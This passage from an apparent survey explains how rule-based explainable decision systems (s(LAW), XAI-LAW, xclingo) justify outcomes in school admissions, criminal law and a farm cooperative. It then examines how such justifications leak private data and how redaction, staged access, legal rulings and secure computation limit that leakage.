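        the school is close to home or work, because
            we assume force majeure.
    there is no evidence of an exception, because
        student 3 has a B1 certificate.
```

The official has to decide whether force majeure applies. When the researchers added the condition `not force_majeure` to the query, s(CASP) found no answer, so student 3 gets the place only if force majeure is assumed. The line above the one about force majeure is misleading, because the school is in another district and is "close" only under the rule. A parent who knew the distance might reasonably think someone had entered the wrong address.

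The results for all six students were:

| Student | Circumstances | Gets a place? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, B1 | Yes | The recorded evidence |
| 2 | Large family, sibling at the school, no B1 | No | The missing level of English |
| 3 | Large family, B1, another district | Yes | Whether there is force majeure |
| 4 | Sibling at the school, no information on benefits or B1 | Yes | Whether both are true |
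| 5 | Foreign student who meets no other requirement | Yes | Whether the school uses its criterion |
| 6 | Member of an ethnic group that the school favours | No | The criterion's unlawfulness |

Each "yes" means only that the student gets a place in at least one answer set. For student 4, the researchers also ran the opposite query, and it succeeded on the assumption that the family receives no benefits. An office that stopped at the first "yes" might admit a child based on a certificate nobody had seen, but it would know which documents to request if it ran both queries.

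Refusals also come with reasons. Student 2's justification gives the missing English certificate as a reason, but it also lists every other criterion the school might have used. Few parents would understand the line about any criterion "not equal foreign_student, nor specific_etnia".

### What the program changes in the rules

The six student cases test whether the patterns behave as intended. The paper does not compare any of the answers with a real admission decision, and it reports no trial with officials or parents.

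The program also leaves out the points, which Arias and colleagues plan to add later, so its decisions can differ from the schools'. For example, an only child with no benefits and no disability in the family has no common circumstance, so the program refuses a place even if the child lives next door to the school, unless one of the school's own criteria applies. Under the official scale, the same child has at least 12 points and would get in if the school had room.

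Student 5 shows the opposite distortion. The program admits this student without the B1 certificate, based only on the school's own criterion, which is worth three points on the official scale. It thus turns the small discretion that the law leaves to each school into a separate route to admission.

Another problem is that the pair of rules for discretion makes a separate choice for each student. If two foreign students applied, the program would allow four combinations of choices. In two of them, the school would count the criterion for one student but not the other, which a school that has published an objective criterion can't do. Making one choice for the criterion, as the force majeure rules already do for their term, would remove both of these combinations.

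The paper also describes a hypothetical procedure for allocating places in public care homes, which the researchers didn't encode. Income and health would determine 90% of the points, and a team of specialists would award the other 10% by criteria they had agreed on. Separating the two parts would be useful because it would show when the specialists' points could change the order of applicants. Their ten points could reverse the order of two applicants with 80 and 72 of the 90 regulated points, but not of two with 80 and 65, so nobody would need to argue about the specialists' points in the second case.

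Arias and colleagues don't report that any authority has used s(LAW). For 2026/27, the instructions in the Boletín Oficial de la Comunidad de Madrid require every publicly funded school to use the region's own system, Raíces, which calculates the draw and allocates the places.

### Vague terms in Italian criminal law

*XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to crimes, encoding articles of the Italian Criminal Code for an ordinary grounding solver. Under these articles, snatching an object is snatch theft, but it becomes robbery if the violence extends to the victim. Which crime it is depends partly on how firmly the object was attached to the victim's body, and the law provides no scale for that.

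The researchers therefore wrote a choice rule with several levels of attachment, whereas s(LAW) would have only two positions for a vague term. The solver returns one answer set for each level, so a judge can see which offence follows from each. Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge can reasonably accept what holds in every answer set and should look more closely at what holds in only a few.

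New evidence can eliminate levels. In the paper's example, a photograph shows a gap between a victim's handbag and her waist, and the team adds a constraint that excludes every level below 2. Elsewhere, earrings fixed to the earlobes have level 4, so higher numbers seem to mean a tighter fit. If so, the constraint removes the loose levels, which are the ones the photograph supports. Someone who read only the verdict would have trouble noticing this.

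The project generates explanations with xclingo2, a newer version of xclingo, using a sentence written for each rule. In one example, the explanation tree shows that the conclusion that Carlo injured Beatrice follows from his having caused her a skin lesion and intended to harm her. Producing such an explanation took 0.078 seconds on average over 30 test cases. A second tool, xASP, which draws the derivation as a graph, took 1.65 seconds.

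Conflicting court rulings created a difficulty that doesn't arise in the Madrid program. In 2008 Italy's highest court treated neck pain as an illness, while in 2022 a court in Bari treated it as mere pain. The first ruling comes from a higher court and the second is more recent, and both are recognised reasons for precedence. *XAI-LAW* marks the case as a contradiction and leaves it to a person. It also learns rules from past judgments and marks any outcome that relies on a learned rule, because earlier judgments guide Italian courts but aren't part of the legal code.

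*A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026), which describes another rule-based tool, instead attributes contradictions mostly to badly encoded rules or forgotten exceptions. That is plausible for a system that, like this one, relies on enacted law and leaves out case law. Once judges' rulings are added to the program, some contradictions will come from the law itself.

Dovier and colleagues say that s(CASP), and therefore s(LAW), scales badly and may answer a query even when the program has no answer set. The second problem applies if a programmer has switched off the global checks. Neither project has run the other's rules, so there is no direct comparison of how they scale. *XAI-LAW* is free to use online, but the paper doesn't report that any court has adopted it.

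### Whether a program fixes the meaning of a law

The usual objection to encoding a law is that the programmer has to decide what it means. Legal language is deliberately open in places, so that courts can apply it to cases nobody foresaw. A term such as "without undue delay" has no obvious translation into a rule, so a programmer who translates it makes a decision that belongs to officials and judges, and hides it in code that few of them will read.

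Arias and colleagues accept that earlier programs had this problem. A Prolog program computes a single outcome, so an expert had to choose one interpretation in advance. They suggest that either legislators could write laws with fewer vague terms, which computers can apply more easily, or programmers could use a language that keeps the vagueness. s(LAW) takes the second approach and produces an answer set for each reading, with a justification that shows which reading was used.

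This is a good answer for the terms that the programmer recognised as open, but it doesn't help with the others. In the Madrid program, the ethnic criterion is unlawful because someone wrote a fact stating that it discriminates by race. Nobody wrote a similar fact about the criterion for foreign students. Because the rule contains `not unlawful(C)`, the program treats that criterion as lawful, which favours the school. A lawyer might well argue that it discriminates by nationality, but the program covers only discrimination by sex, race or religion.

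Language models don't remove the problem either. When Dovier and colleagues asked ChatGPT to encode how firmly an object is attached to a victim, it wrote rules that count any physical attachment as tight and so leave out the distinction that the judge would have to draw.

Programmers could leave more terms open, but someone has to decide which doubts are serious enough to include. A parent can challenge that decision only if she can compare the rule with the legal text, and the justifications in s(LAW) don't cite the legal articles their steps are based on. *A decision-support system applied to Law* gives the legal source of each rule that led to a conclusion. Adding such references to the sentence templates in s(LAW) would take little work.

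## What a justification reveals about other people and about the rules

The lines of a justification that a member needs to check a decision are often ones that somebody else wants to keep private. In school admissions, for example, Madrid's points scale gives two points to victims of gender-based violence or terrorism. A justification that listed every point would disclose a victim's status in a letter that a classmate's parents or a violent former partner might read. Fidilio-Allende and Arias worry about such disclosures, and they also treat the wages and productivity of farms in a cooperative as confidential.

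### Who wants secrecy and who wants reasons

| Confidential matter | Who can ask for secrecy | Who can ask for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own sensitive data | The person whom the decision concerns | The same person, and members who want to compare decisions |
| Other people's data | Those other people | Someone who lost out to them |
| Trade secrets in the rules | The company that developed the rules | The people whom the rules affect |
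| Rules that people could game | The organisation and its honest members | The people whom the rules affect |

Bea can read her own wage without harming anyone. Her neighbours also have some claim to see her justification, to compare it with their own, but she can reasonably object to their reading her payroll records.

Explaining a refusal is harder when the reason lies in another person's file. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who learns that she asked for too much pay. If she then sees the firm accept a very similar application, she can infer something about the other person's salary. In the Madrid example, Marta missed the last school place because she had 27 points and Pablo had 29, so a full explanation of the decision would describe Pablo's family.

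Trade secrets matter most to companies. A lender may have spent years on its scoring rules, and Zhong, Chen and Rudin argue in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) that lenders would not use a model that competitors could easily reconstruct. They also cite the head of the US consumer finance regulator, who said in 2022 that the law entitles every refused credit applicant to a specific explanation. Such explanations tend to contain pieces of the rule. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, one explanation of a bank's decision is that a checking-account value above 0.50 would have changed the result. This helps the applicant but also gives a competitor one of the bank's thresholds. The cooperative has a much weaker case for secrecy because its members adopted the rules themselves.

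The members want farms to react to the 0.4 rule, because a farm that raises its wages to qualify does what they hoped for. But suppose the treasurer inspects the payroll of any farm whose reported wage is at most 20 above the threshold. A farm that knew this could report 1,621 and avoid the inspection. It makes sense to keep a rule secret if people can satisfy it without serving its purpose. Even then, somebody besides the treasurer should know the rule, or he could inspect only the farms he dislikes.

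### What Bea's refusal discloses

Shortened and lightly edited, the full justification for Bea's refusal reads:

```
there is no evidence that the farm bea gets surplus energy, because
    the farm bea is a member, and
    there is no evidence that the farm bea pays fairly, because
        the farm bea pays each worker 1500 a month, and
        the farm bea produces 4000 per worker a month, and
        1500 is less than 0.4 times 4000.
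```

Anyone who reads this justification learns the wage Bea pays. The cooperative could redact the last three lines, but her neighbour Carl may be able to infer something about her wage without seeing any justification. He has read the policy, and he knows that Bea's farm is a member, produces 4,000 per worker and owes no fees, so he can work out that it gets energy exactly when it pays at least 1,600. When he hears that it got none, he can conclude that she pays less than 1,600, provided the clerk entered a wage at all. He can learn from approvals too. Since Ana got energy, he knows that her wage is at or above her threshold.

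If Carl didn't know whether Bea had paid her fees, the refusal would leave him with two possible grounds. He could work out which one applied from a redacted justification that kept the line about fair pay, so hiding the number does little good if the conclusion drawn from it remains. A figure added to be helpful can also reveal another one. If the letter states that the required wage is 1,600, anyone who knows the rule can divide by 0.4 to get Bea's output.

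A justification can also disclose a fact that it leaves out. Suppose an admissions office lists a child's points but omits those that rest on sensitive facts. The letter shows 15 points for a sibling, 12 for a home in the same town and a total of 29, so two points are missing. Only one heading on the Madrid scale is worth two points, so the reader knows that the child's family has suffered gender-based violence or terrorism. Removing the total would hide the gap, but the family could no longer check the addition.

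A note that "some reasons are confidential" has the same weakness if only such families receive it. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026), which tests how much decision models disclose, reports a similar problem. Models could correctly withhold a protected label but still release scores that gave information about it, and a fallback response could also reveal the label.

### Repeated questions

Suppose the cooperative's website lets any member ask whether a farm would get energy if its output were different. This is useful for planning, but Carl can use it to find Bea's wage. He starts out knowing only that it is at least 1,000 euros and below 2,000:

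1. He asks about an output of 3,750, for which the required wage is 1,500. The answer is yes, so she pays between 1,500 and 2,000.
2. He asks about 4,375, for which the required wage is 1,750. The answer is no, so she pays less than 1,750.
3. He asks about 4,062.50, for which the required wage is 1,625. The answer is again no, which leaves 1,500 to 1,625.

Each answer halves the range, so after n questions it is 1000 / 2ⁿ euros wide. Ten questions narrow it to about 98 cents, which leaves one possible wage if the records contain only whole euros.

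The same method can uncover a secret rule. If Bea didn't know the figure 0.4, she could vary her own wage until she found that the answer changes at 1,600, and then divide 1,600 by her output. A limit of one question per member wouldn't help much, because ten members could pool their answers.

Ordinary decisions can also reveal more when combined over time. Suppose Bea's output falls to 3,700 next month and she gets energy at the same wage. Carl already knew that she pays less than 1,600, and now he also knows that she pays at least 1,480.

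Copying a decision rule by asking many questions is called model extraction. Ezzeddine (2026), in *Analyzing the Interplay Between Privacy, Explainability, and Fairness in Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, studies how explanations help people extract models and find out whether a model learned from a particular person's record. The second risk doesn't arise for rules that people wrote by hand.

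Zhong and colleagues try to slow the copying by giving narrower reasons. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an income below 5,000. It could tell a young applicant that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with incomes below 5,000. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that older people with low incomes are also refused. In general, their method takes all the conditions of a rule that the applicant meets and adds a few others that are true of her, chosen so that the description fits as few people as possible.

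Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data, with simulated attackers who could each ask 2,000 questions. On two of the sets, attackers usually produced less accurate copies of the model than when the lender stated the rule. The benefit was less clear on the third. In some tests, giving the narrower reasons revealed hardly more than giving no reasons at all. They concede that no method protects a model perfectly, because an attacker who asks enough questions can copy it even without explanations.

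This protection can mislead the applicant. She may well think that her age counted against her and apply again when she turns 21. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but she still wouldn't learn from it that her age was irrelevant.

### Stating who must know what

Carl knows that Bea pays less than 1,600 because every wage compatible with what he has seen is below that figure. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, defines knowing this way. Finkbeiner and colleagues combine it with a logic of time and causes. An organisation can then specify what one person must learn and what another must not, and a program can check whether a model of the system meets both requirements.

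They call each participant an agent. A run is one complete course of events, and each agent observes only part of it. The central expression is K, for "knows":

```
K_a φ holds at step i of a run  ↔  φ holds at step i of every run
                                    that looks the same to a up to step i
```

"Agent a knows φ if φ is true in every course of events that a cannot tell apart from the actual one." Carl cannot tell apart the courses of events in which Bea pays 1,200, 1,500 or 1,599. Her wage is below 1,600 in all of them, so he knows that, but he doesn't know that it is 1,500.

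Their main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. Bidder 1 should be able to find out why she lost, but she shouldn't find out when Bidder 2 bids:

```
□( (¬w₁ ∧ ¬o ∧ ●o)  →  ∃X. K₁( X causes ¬w₁ ) )
□ ¬K₁ b₂
```

"At every step (□), if the auction is closed now (¬o) but was open one step ago (●o), and Bidder 1 has not won (¬w₁), then there is some X that she knows to be the cause. At every step, Bidder 1 does not know that Bidder 2 is bidding (b₂)." The cause X may concern only her own bids. It describes what she would have had to do differently to get another result if everyone else had acted the same.

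In one run the auction is open for three steps. Bidder 2 bids at the second step, Bidders 1 and 3 bid at the third, and Bidder 2 wins. Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at the first step, or at the second if she had been lucky in the tie. If she can't see the other bids, she can't rule out that Bidder 2 bid at the first step, in which case a bid at the second would have been useless. She therefore doesn't know the cause of her loss.

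Finkbeiner and colleagues compared three designs. In each, Bidder 1 sees her own bids, her own result and whether the auction is open.

| What else Bidder 1 sees | Does she know what she should have done? | Does Bidder 2's bid stay private? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| Every bid | Yes | No |
| A signal at the first bid, without a name | Yes | Yes with three to five bidders, no with two |

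She learns from the signal when she was too late, but not who bid before her. With only two bidders, though, a signal when she hasn't bid must come from the other one. Of the auctions tested, only the one in which she sees every bid met a stronger requirement, that she know which of the *other* bidders' actions caused her loss.

A school could tell Marta's parents that she had 27 points and that the last child admitted had 29. They would learn how many points she needed without learning anything about a particular family. If Pablo were the only other applicant, however, they would know that the 29 points were his.

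Signals can reveal too much in large groups as well. In another test, each player picks heads or tails, and everyone wins only if all the picks match. A player gets a signal when hers was the only pick that differed. The signal explains the loss, but she then knows what everyone else picked, however many players there are.

Checking whether a system meets such demands takes more than one run, because knowledge depends on comparing runs. Finkbeiner and Siber, in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, therefore treat explainability as a property of the whole set of runs. The algorithm in the 2025 paper starts from a model with finitely many states. It translates "a knows" into "in every run that looks the same to a", and adds a copy of the model's variables for each run it compares.

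∃X is harder to handle because X stands for a set of possible action sequences, and there are far too many such sets to try. But an outcome has only one cause, in this sense, at any given point of a run, so the algorithm checks whether that cause is the same in all the runs that look alike to the agent. It does this by checking whether each action sequence belongs to the cause in all of those runs or in none of them. If this holds for every sequence, the agent knows the cause.

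With five bidders, the prototype took about eight seconds to check the first demand and at most 1.2 seconds to check privacy. The size of the model grows exponentially with the number of bidders, and the running times grew with it. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the algorithm worked for every formula in the logic. The corrected version limits it to formulas that don't use "or" in certain places, because the algorithm could otherwise accept a false formula. The demands on the auction meet this restriction.

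The tests cover an auction and some simple games, so the cooperative would have to build its own model and divide wages into a finite number of bands. It would also have to list what Carl already knows about Bea, and if it left anything out, a system that leaks information could pass the check. The definition of knowledge also doesn't account for probabilities. If Bea pays less than 1,600 in 99 of the 100 runs that look the same to Carl, he doesn't "know" that she does, even though it is probably true.

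### When the outcome gives away the secret

Sometimes nobody can keep the secret, however well they design the justification. Sonna, Grastien and Benn (2025), in *Beyond Verification*, show when this happens with a rule for paying tutors a supplement:

```
supplement  ↔  (D ∧ (E ∨ H)) ∨ S
```

"A tutor gets the supplement if they are a doctoral student (D) who is experienced (E) or works extra hours (H), or if they are sick (S)." This rule is public, as are each tutor's student status, experience and supplement. Extra hours and illness are private, and illness is the secret to protect. All four tutors in the table are sick and get the supplement.

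| Tutor | Doctoral student | Experienced | Extra hours | Does the supplement reveal the illness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toto | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the public facts are enough to earn it |
| Tata | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, nothing else could have earned it |
| Tintin | Yes | No | Yes | No, extra hours could have earned it |
| Tete | Yes | No | No | No, an observer can't tell Tete from Tintin |

A decision discloses the secret if every possible person with the same public facts and outcome shares it. Sonna and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when no ground for the outcome both fits the public facts and leaves out the secret. Such a ground protects a person even if it isn't true of them. For example, a ground that includes extra hours protects Tete, who works none, because an observer can't rule them out.

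For Tata the conflict is unavoidable, because anyone who knows the rule and sees the supplement can work out that Tata is ill, even if the university never issues a justification. To keep the illness private, the university would have to hide the rule or the payment, or change the rule.

Illness is Tete's only true ground for the supplement, so an honest justification has to mention it, but the university can protect Tete by showing that justification to Tete alone. For Toto and Tintin, the choice of ground matters. s(CASP) tries rules in the order they were written, so the programmer should put the rule about illness last to let any harmless ground be cited first. But if the university then published only the justifications that cite harmless grounds, the lack of a published justification for Tete would reveal the illness.

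Bea is in Tata's position with respect to Carl, because low pay is the only ground for the refusal that he can't rule out. He can work out that she pays less than 1,600 unless the cooperative hides the refusal, her output or the state of her fees. It can keep the exact figure, 1,500, from him by leaving it out of anything he reads and not answering his questions about her farm.

Sonna and colleagues' test is rather lenient. One healthy tutor who could have the same public facts and outcome is enough to pass it, even if no such tutor exists. The test also assumes that the facts are independent of one another. If sick tutors hardly ever work extra hours, an observer who knows that Tintin is often ill has good reason to suspect why Tintin gets the supplement. Sonna and colleagues applied the test to three models trained on German credit data, with the loan's purpose as the secret, and found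 a leak in one.

A small change to a rule can be enough to protect people. Four other circumstances on the Madrid scale are worth three points each. If victims of violence or terrorism also got three points instead of two, and letters left out all the three-point headings, a three-point gap could have any of five causes. Another child would occasionally lose a place because of the extra point, so the regional authorities should make the decision, not a programmer.

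## Limiting who sees which part of a justification

A regional government can change a points scale. An office that only applies the scale usually can't, but it can decide which lines of a justification each reader sees. The simplest way is redaction, which leaves steps out of the displayed justification without changing the program. Every missing line makes some check harder, so the office also has to decide who will make that check instead.

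### Redacting Ana's justification

In s(CASP), a programmer uses `#show` directives to choose the predicates that appear at the short level of detail. To keep Ana's pay figures from her neighbours, the cooperative could write:

```
#show gets_energy/1, member/1, pays_fairly/1.
#show not suspended/1, not unpaid_fees/1.
```

"Show who gets energy, who is a member and who pays fairly. Also show the lack of evidence of suspension or unpaid fees." The number after each slash is the number of items in the predicate's brackets. The redacted tree is:

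```
the farm ana gets surplus energy, because
    the farm ana is a member, and
    the farm ana pays fairly.
    there is no evidence that the farm ana is suspended, because
        there is no evidence that the farm ana has unpaid fees.
```

This version omits the lines about Ana's wage of 1,800 and her output of 4,000, so the reader cannot check those facts against the records. If Ana really pays 1,300 and a clerk typed 1,800, nobody could tell from this version. The reader also has to trust the step from the figures to "pays fairly".

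Carl loses little from the redaction, since he has no access to Ana's payroll. But if the cooperative redacted Bea's refusal in the same way before sending it to her, it would remove the line she is best able to correct.

*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* presents these directives as a way to control detail, and relying on them to keep secrets is risky. In English output, s(CASP)'s short level also prints predicates that have their own sentence template, even if no `#show` directive selects them. The cooperative wrote templates for `wage` and `output`, so both figures would reappear. To get the tree above, it has to delete those templates from the neighbours' version. Alternatively, it could reword them without the numbers, as in "the farm ana has a recorded wage".

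s(CASP) can hide a step and still show the steps below it. This helps a programmer who wants to see what supports a conclusion, but it is a trap for anyone redacting. Hiding only `pays_fairly` would leave Ana's wage and output directly under the decision.

### Removing nodes in xclingo 2.0

Cabalar and Muñiz (2023), in *Explanation Graphs for Stable Models of Labelled Logic Programs*, give exact definitions of two ways to shorten an explanation. Their tool, xclingo 2.0, represents an explanation as a graph. Each statement in the answer set is a node, and arrows lead to it from the conditions of the rule that produced it. One path in Ana's graph is:

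```
wage(ana, 1800)  →  pays_fairly(ana)  →  gets_energy(ana)
```

The first operation removes nodes and keeps the rest connected. If A is the set of nodes to remove, the new graph has an arrow from p to q whenever the old graph had a path

```
p → r₁ → ... → rₖ → q      with every r in A, and p and q not in A
```

Cabalar and Muñiz use the term "node forgetting" for removing nodes from a justification graph and drawing an arrow between two remaining nodes if the old graph linked them directly or only through removed nodes. For example, if `pays_fairly(ana)` is removed, an arrow leads straight from Ana's wage to her energy. This changes only the graph, and the program keeps all its rules.

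The second operation, edge pruning, cuts the arrows that leave a chosen statement or enter a statement produced by a chosen rule. The order of the two operations affects the result, and xclingo 2.0 always prunes edges before it removes nodes. Suppose a university's graph leads from a tutor's illness to "special circumstances" and from there to a pay supplement. If the university only removes the middle node, the illness becomes the direct reason for the supplement. Nothing connects the two if it first cuts the arrow from the middle node to the supplement.

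Programmers control both operations with comments that begin with `%!`. A `%!trace` comment gives a statement its own sentence, and xclingo removes every statement without one from the justification. If a programmer later adds a predicate about illness, it stays hidden until someone writes a sentence for it. At the middle level of s(CASP), the new predicate would appear immediately.

Cabalar and Muñiz demonstrate the comments on a small database of weddings and divorces. The program treats Brad as single because he is a person and it can't prove that he is married. It infers that he is a person only because his name occurs in a wedding record. Unless the programmer mutes that step, the explanation of why Brad is single includes his wedding to Angelina in 2014. Several single people have married more than once, so the program has 32 explanations without muting and one with it.

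They muted it because a wedding is an odd reason for being single, but this also keeps a former wife out of Brad's explanation. Merging explanations helps too, because if several histories lead to the same text, a reader can't tell which one is Brad's.

### Choosing the explanation that discloses least

Redaction deletes lines from a single proof. When a decision has several sufficient grounds, an organisation can instead look for one it can show in full. The first attempts to measure this, from 2022 and 2023, concern staff rotas and teams.

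Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh (2023), in *A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems*, simply count the statements in an explanation that the reader has no right to see. For an explanation E, the privacy loss ρ is:

```
ρ(E) = |E| − (number of statements in E that the reader may see)
```

In their example, only one employee can work each shift, and Thanos asks why he didn't get the Tuesday shifts he wanted. One explanation is that Rose has the morning shift and nobody can share it. Another is that Vicky has the afternoon shift and nobody can share that. Thanos may see the general rules and Rose's wishes, but not Vicky's. The first explanation has a privacy loss of 2 − 2 = 0 and the second 2 − 1 = 1, so the system shows him the first one.

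Their algorithm, QUERIES, finds an explanation as follows:

1. It gives a large weight to every statement that the reader may see.
2. It adds the opposite of what it has to explain, for example "Thanos works on Tuesday morning".
3. It searches for a set of statements that contradict one another, from which it could not drop any without ending the contradiction. Where there is a choice, it prefers statements with large weights.
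4. It takes out the statement added in step 2. The rest is the explanation.

If Thanos asks how he *could* get the shift, the algorithm instead looks for a minimal set of statements the company would have to give up.

The weights don't quite match the measure. Suppose visible statements weigh 100 and private ones 1. An explanation with two visible statements and no private ones weighs 200, while one with three visible statements and a private one weighs 301. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, the solver chooses the largest total, so it would pick the second explanation, even though the first discloses nothing private.

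The first test of QUERIES used 14 random rotas with 10 to 75 employees and as many shifts, over ten days. QUERIES took longer on larger rotas, and longer to answer "how" questions than "why" questions. A second test, with 40 employees, varied the share of colleagues whose wishes each employee could see, from none to all. As the share grew, privacy loss fell and the running time hardly changed. Eleven problems about assigning jobs to machines gave similar results to the first test.

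They also asked 60 people recruited online to imagine that a rota had ignored their wishes. Participants chose between an explanation that named a colleague and the colleague's private wish, and one that cited only a public rule. The public rule received 83.4% of choices, and 54% of those who chose it said they were satisfied with it. Participants called it fairer and more informative. However, the study measured preferences and didn't test whether participants could find a mistake. An explanation such as "No two employees can work the same shift" doesn't reveal who got the shift or whether that person deserved priority, so it is of little use to an employee who suspects favouritism.

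Counting also treats a wish for free evenings and a medical diagnosis as equally private. A higher weight for the diagnosis would easily fix this, but the count would still leave out what the reader can infer from the statements that remain. Georgara, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sierra (2022), in *Privacy-Aware Explanations for Team Formation*, had tried to measure that. In their example, a teacher's software divides a class into project teams, and Beth asks why Jack is in her team instead of her friend Alex. The draft answer is that the team would have had a less diverse mix of personalities with Alex.

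Before Beth sees the answer, a "privacy breach detector" estimates what she would believe after reading it. The detector combines what she already knows with the draft answer, using rules such as "a team is diverse if its members have different personality roles". It then compares each probability she would assign with a threshold, such as 0.5. Giving Alex a 0.3 chance of being a "leader" would not breach his privacy, but giving Jack a 0.7 chance of being an "implementer" would breach Jack's, and the software would have to find another answer or give none.

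Georgara and colleagues describe a framework but report no experiment. The software would need to know Beth's beliefs beforehand, which a school can only guess. A fixed threshold also doesn't always reflect how much an answer reveals. An answer that raises her estimate from 0.69 to 0.70 counts as a breach, although she learns almost nothing from it, while one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 passes.

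Other work from these years hid names after finding the reasons. *Explaining Preference-Driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2022) presents EXPRES, a system that explains why a rota leaves some wishes unmet. In user studies at the bank J.P. Morgan, employees preferred its explanations to ones written by people. Vasileiou and colleagues recommend similar masking when every explanation contains something private, for example replacing "Rose or Thanos" with "at most one employee". Vasileiou continued this research in the dissertation *Explainable Decision-Making* (2025). The 2025 work on auctions and tutors' pay returned to inference. It replaced guesses about one reader's beliefs with a check of every case that would look the same to that reader.

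The cooperative could apply the counting method to s(CASP) by asking for all the proofs of a decision and choosing the one with the lowest loss. This would help a farm that qualifies under two rules, but not Bea, whose refusal has only one ground.

### More detail for some readers than for others

Bea's wage is private from Carl, not from Bea, so it makes sense to give them different versions. The cooperative could arrange access in stages:

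| Reader | What they see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Carl and other neighbours | The policy and, at most, a redacted tree | Whether the stated ground is in the policy |
| Bea | A short reason with her own figures and the threshold | Her recorded wage and output, and the comparison |
| The treasurer | The tree at the middle level, including the "no evidence" lines | The facts against the register, and missing entries |
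| An auditor from outside the office | The long tree, the program and all the records | The rules against the bylaw, and equal treatment of farms |

Bea's letter could consist of two sentences: "Your recorded wage is 1,500 and your recorded output is 4,000. You would have received energy if your wage had been at least 1,600." She doesn't need the steps about wages that nobody recorded. The auditor can check those steps for her.

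All versions should come from the same proof. If the office ran the query again for each reader, s(CASP) might find a different ground, and the auditor would check a reason that Bea never received. It is safer to store the long tree once and produce the shorter versions by deleting lines. The auditor can then compare the letter with the stored tree and see whether the letter left out something Bea needed, such as unpaid fees that would also have lost her the energy.

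Staged access works best for facts in other people's files. Marta's parents need to see only her total of 27 points and the last admitted child's 29. The auditor opens Pablo's file and confirms that his family is large and that his mother attended the school, so Marta's parents can rely on the check without reading about Pablo's family. They have to trust the auditor, who should therefore not be a friend of the headteacher. In a small cooperative, the person who audits the payroll should not be a neighbour who is curious about what others earn.

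EU law uses a similar arrangement in lawsuits about trade secrets. Under a 2016 directive, a court can restrict access to a secret document to a few people and publish its judgment with the secret passages removed. Those people must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers, so neither side has to respond to evidence that only its opponent has seen.

### The credit score of a phone customer in Vienna

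Organisations can't always decide for themselves how much of an explanation to withhold. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to which she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court and claimed that it didn't have to disclose more than it already had, because of a trade secret.

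The company had told CK her score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, because the explanation didn't let her understand how the score had come about. The decision became final, but the company still told her nothing new. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered that the company had already met its duty.

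CK then challenged the City Council's decision before Vienna's Administrative Court. A court-appointed expert listed the minimum the company should disclose: the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this, the company should also disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The judges noticed that the score CK had received indicated very good credit, whereas the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford 10 euros a month. They asked the EU court what the company had to tell her, and what should happen if that information included trade secrets or other people's data.

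The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex they are, so that the person understands which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't concise and intelligible enough. For a credit score, the national court could accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result. If the score given to CK, the person in this case, differed from the one behind the refusal, the company has to explain the difference.

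The long justification tree is a detailed description of all the steps, so an organisation that sent a member only the tree would probably fail the test, even if every line was correct. Bea's two-sentence letter comes much closer to passing, because it names the data and what would have changed the result. The court added that the general right of access in the same article covers checking whether personal data are correct. Where the GDPR applies, a member can therefore ask for the recorded figures even if the explanation leaves them out.

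The court decided that a company which believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The judgment rules out laws like Austria's, which generally denied access if it would compromise a business secret, because they fix the result in advance.

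An auditor chosen by the organisation can't replace this procedure. The duty to hand over the information, read literally, applies even without a complaint, but a school authority could hardly send the regulator a file for every child it refuses. Where possible, it would do better to write explanations that are adequate without protected information, and keep the full trees for the other cases.

### Queries on hidden data

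Staged access still leaves somebody who can read everything. Some cryptographic methods avoid this by computing on data that nobody can read.

*PrivaLog* (Jääger and Pankova, 2021) presents a language based on a subset of Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog. A programmer writes ordinary facts and rules and marks each item of data as public or private. Three servers each hold only a share of the private data, which looks like random bits. In a simplified version, Bea's wage of 1,500 could become the numbers 7,212, 5,903 and 8,385, which add up to 21,500. Only the last four digits of the total count. No one can work out her wage from a single number, although the three servers together could recover it.

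The servers also calculate in this form, which changes how a program can run. s(CASP) backtracks as soon as a condition fails. On hidden data, that would reveal that the condition had failed. The servers must therefore follow both branches and combine the results with a hidden bit b, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

```
y = (1 − b) · y₀ + b · y₁
```

The servers set y to the result y₁ if a condition holds and to y₀ if it doesn't, but no server knows which result became y. For a query with several possible answers, the servers compute a bit for each answer that shows whether it meets the condition, and the person who asked receives only the answers whose bit is 1. In Jääger and Pankova's example, these are the ships with a certain cargo that can reach a port, with their travel times.

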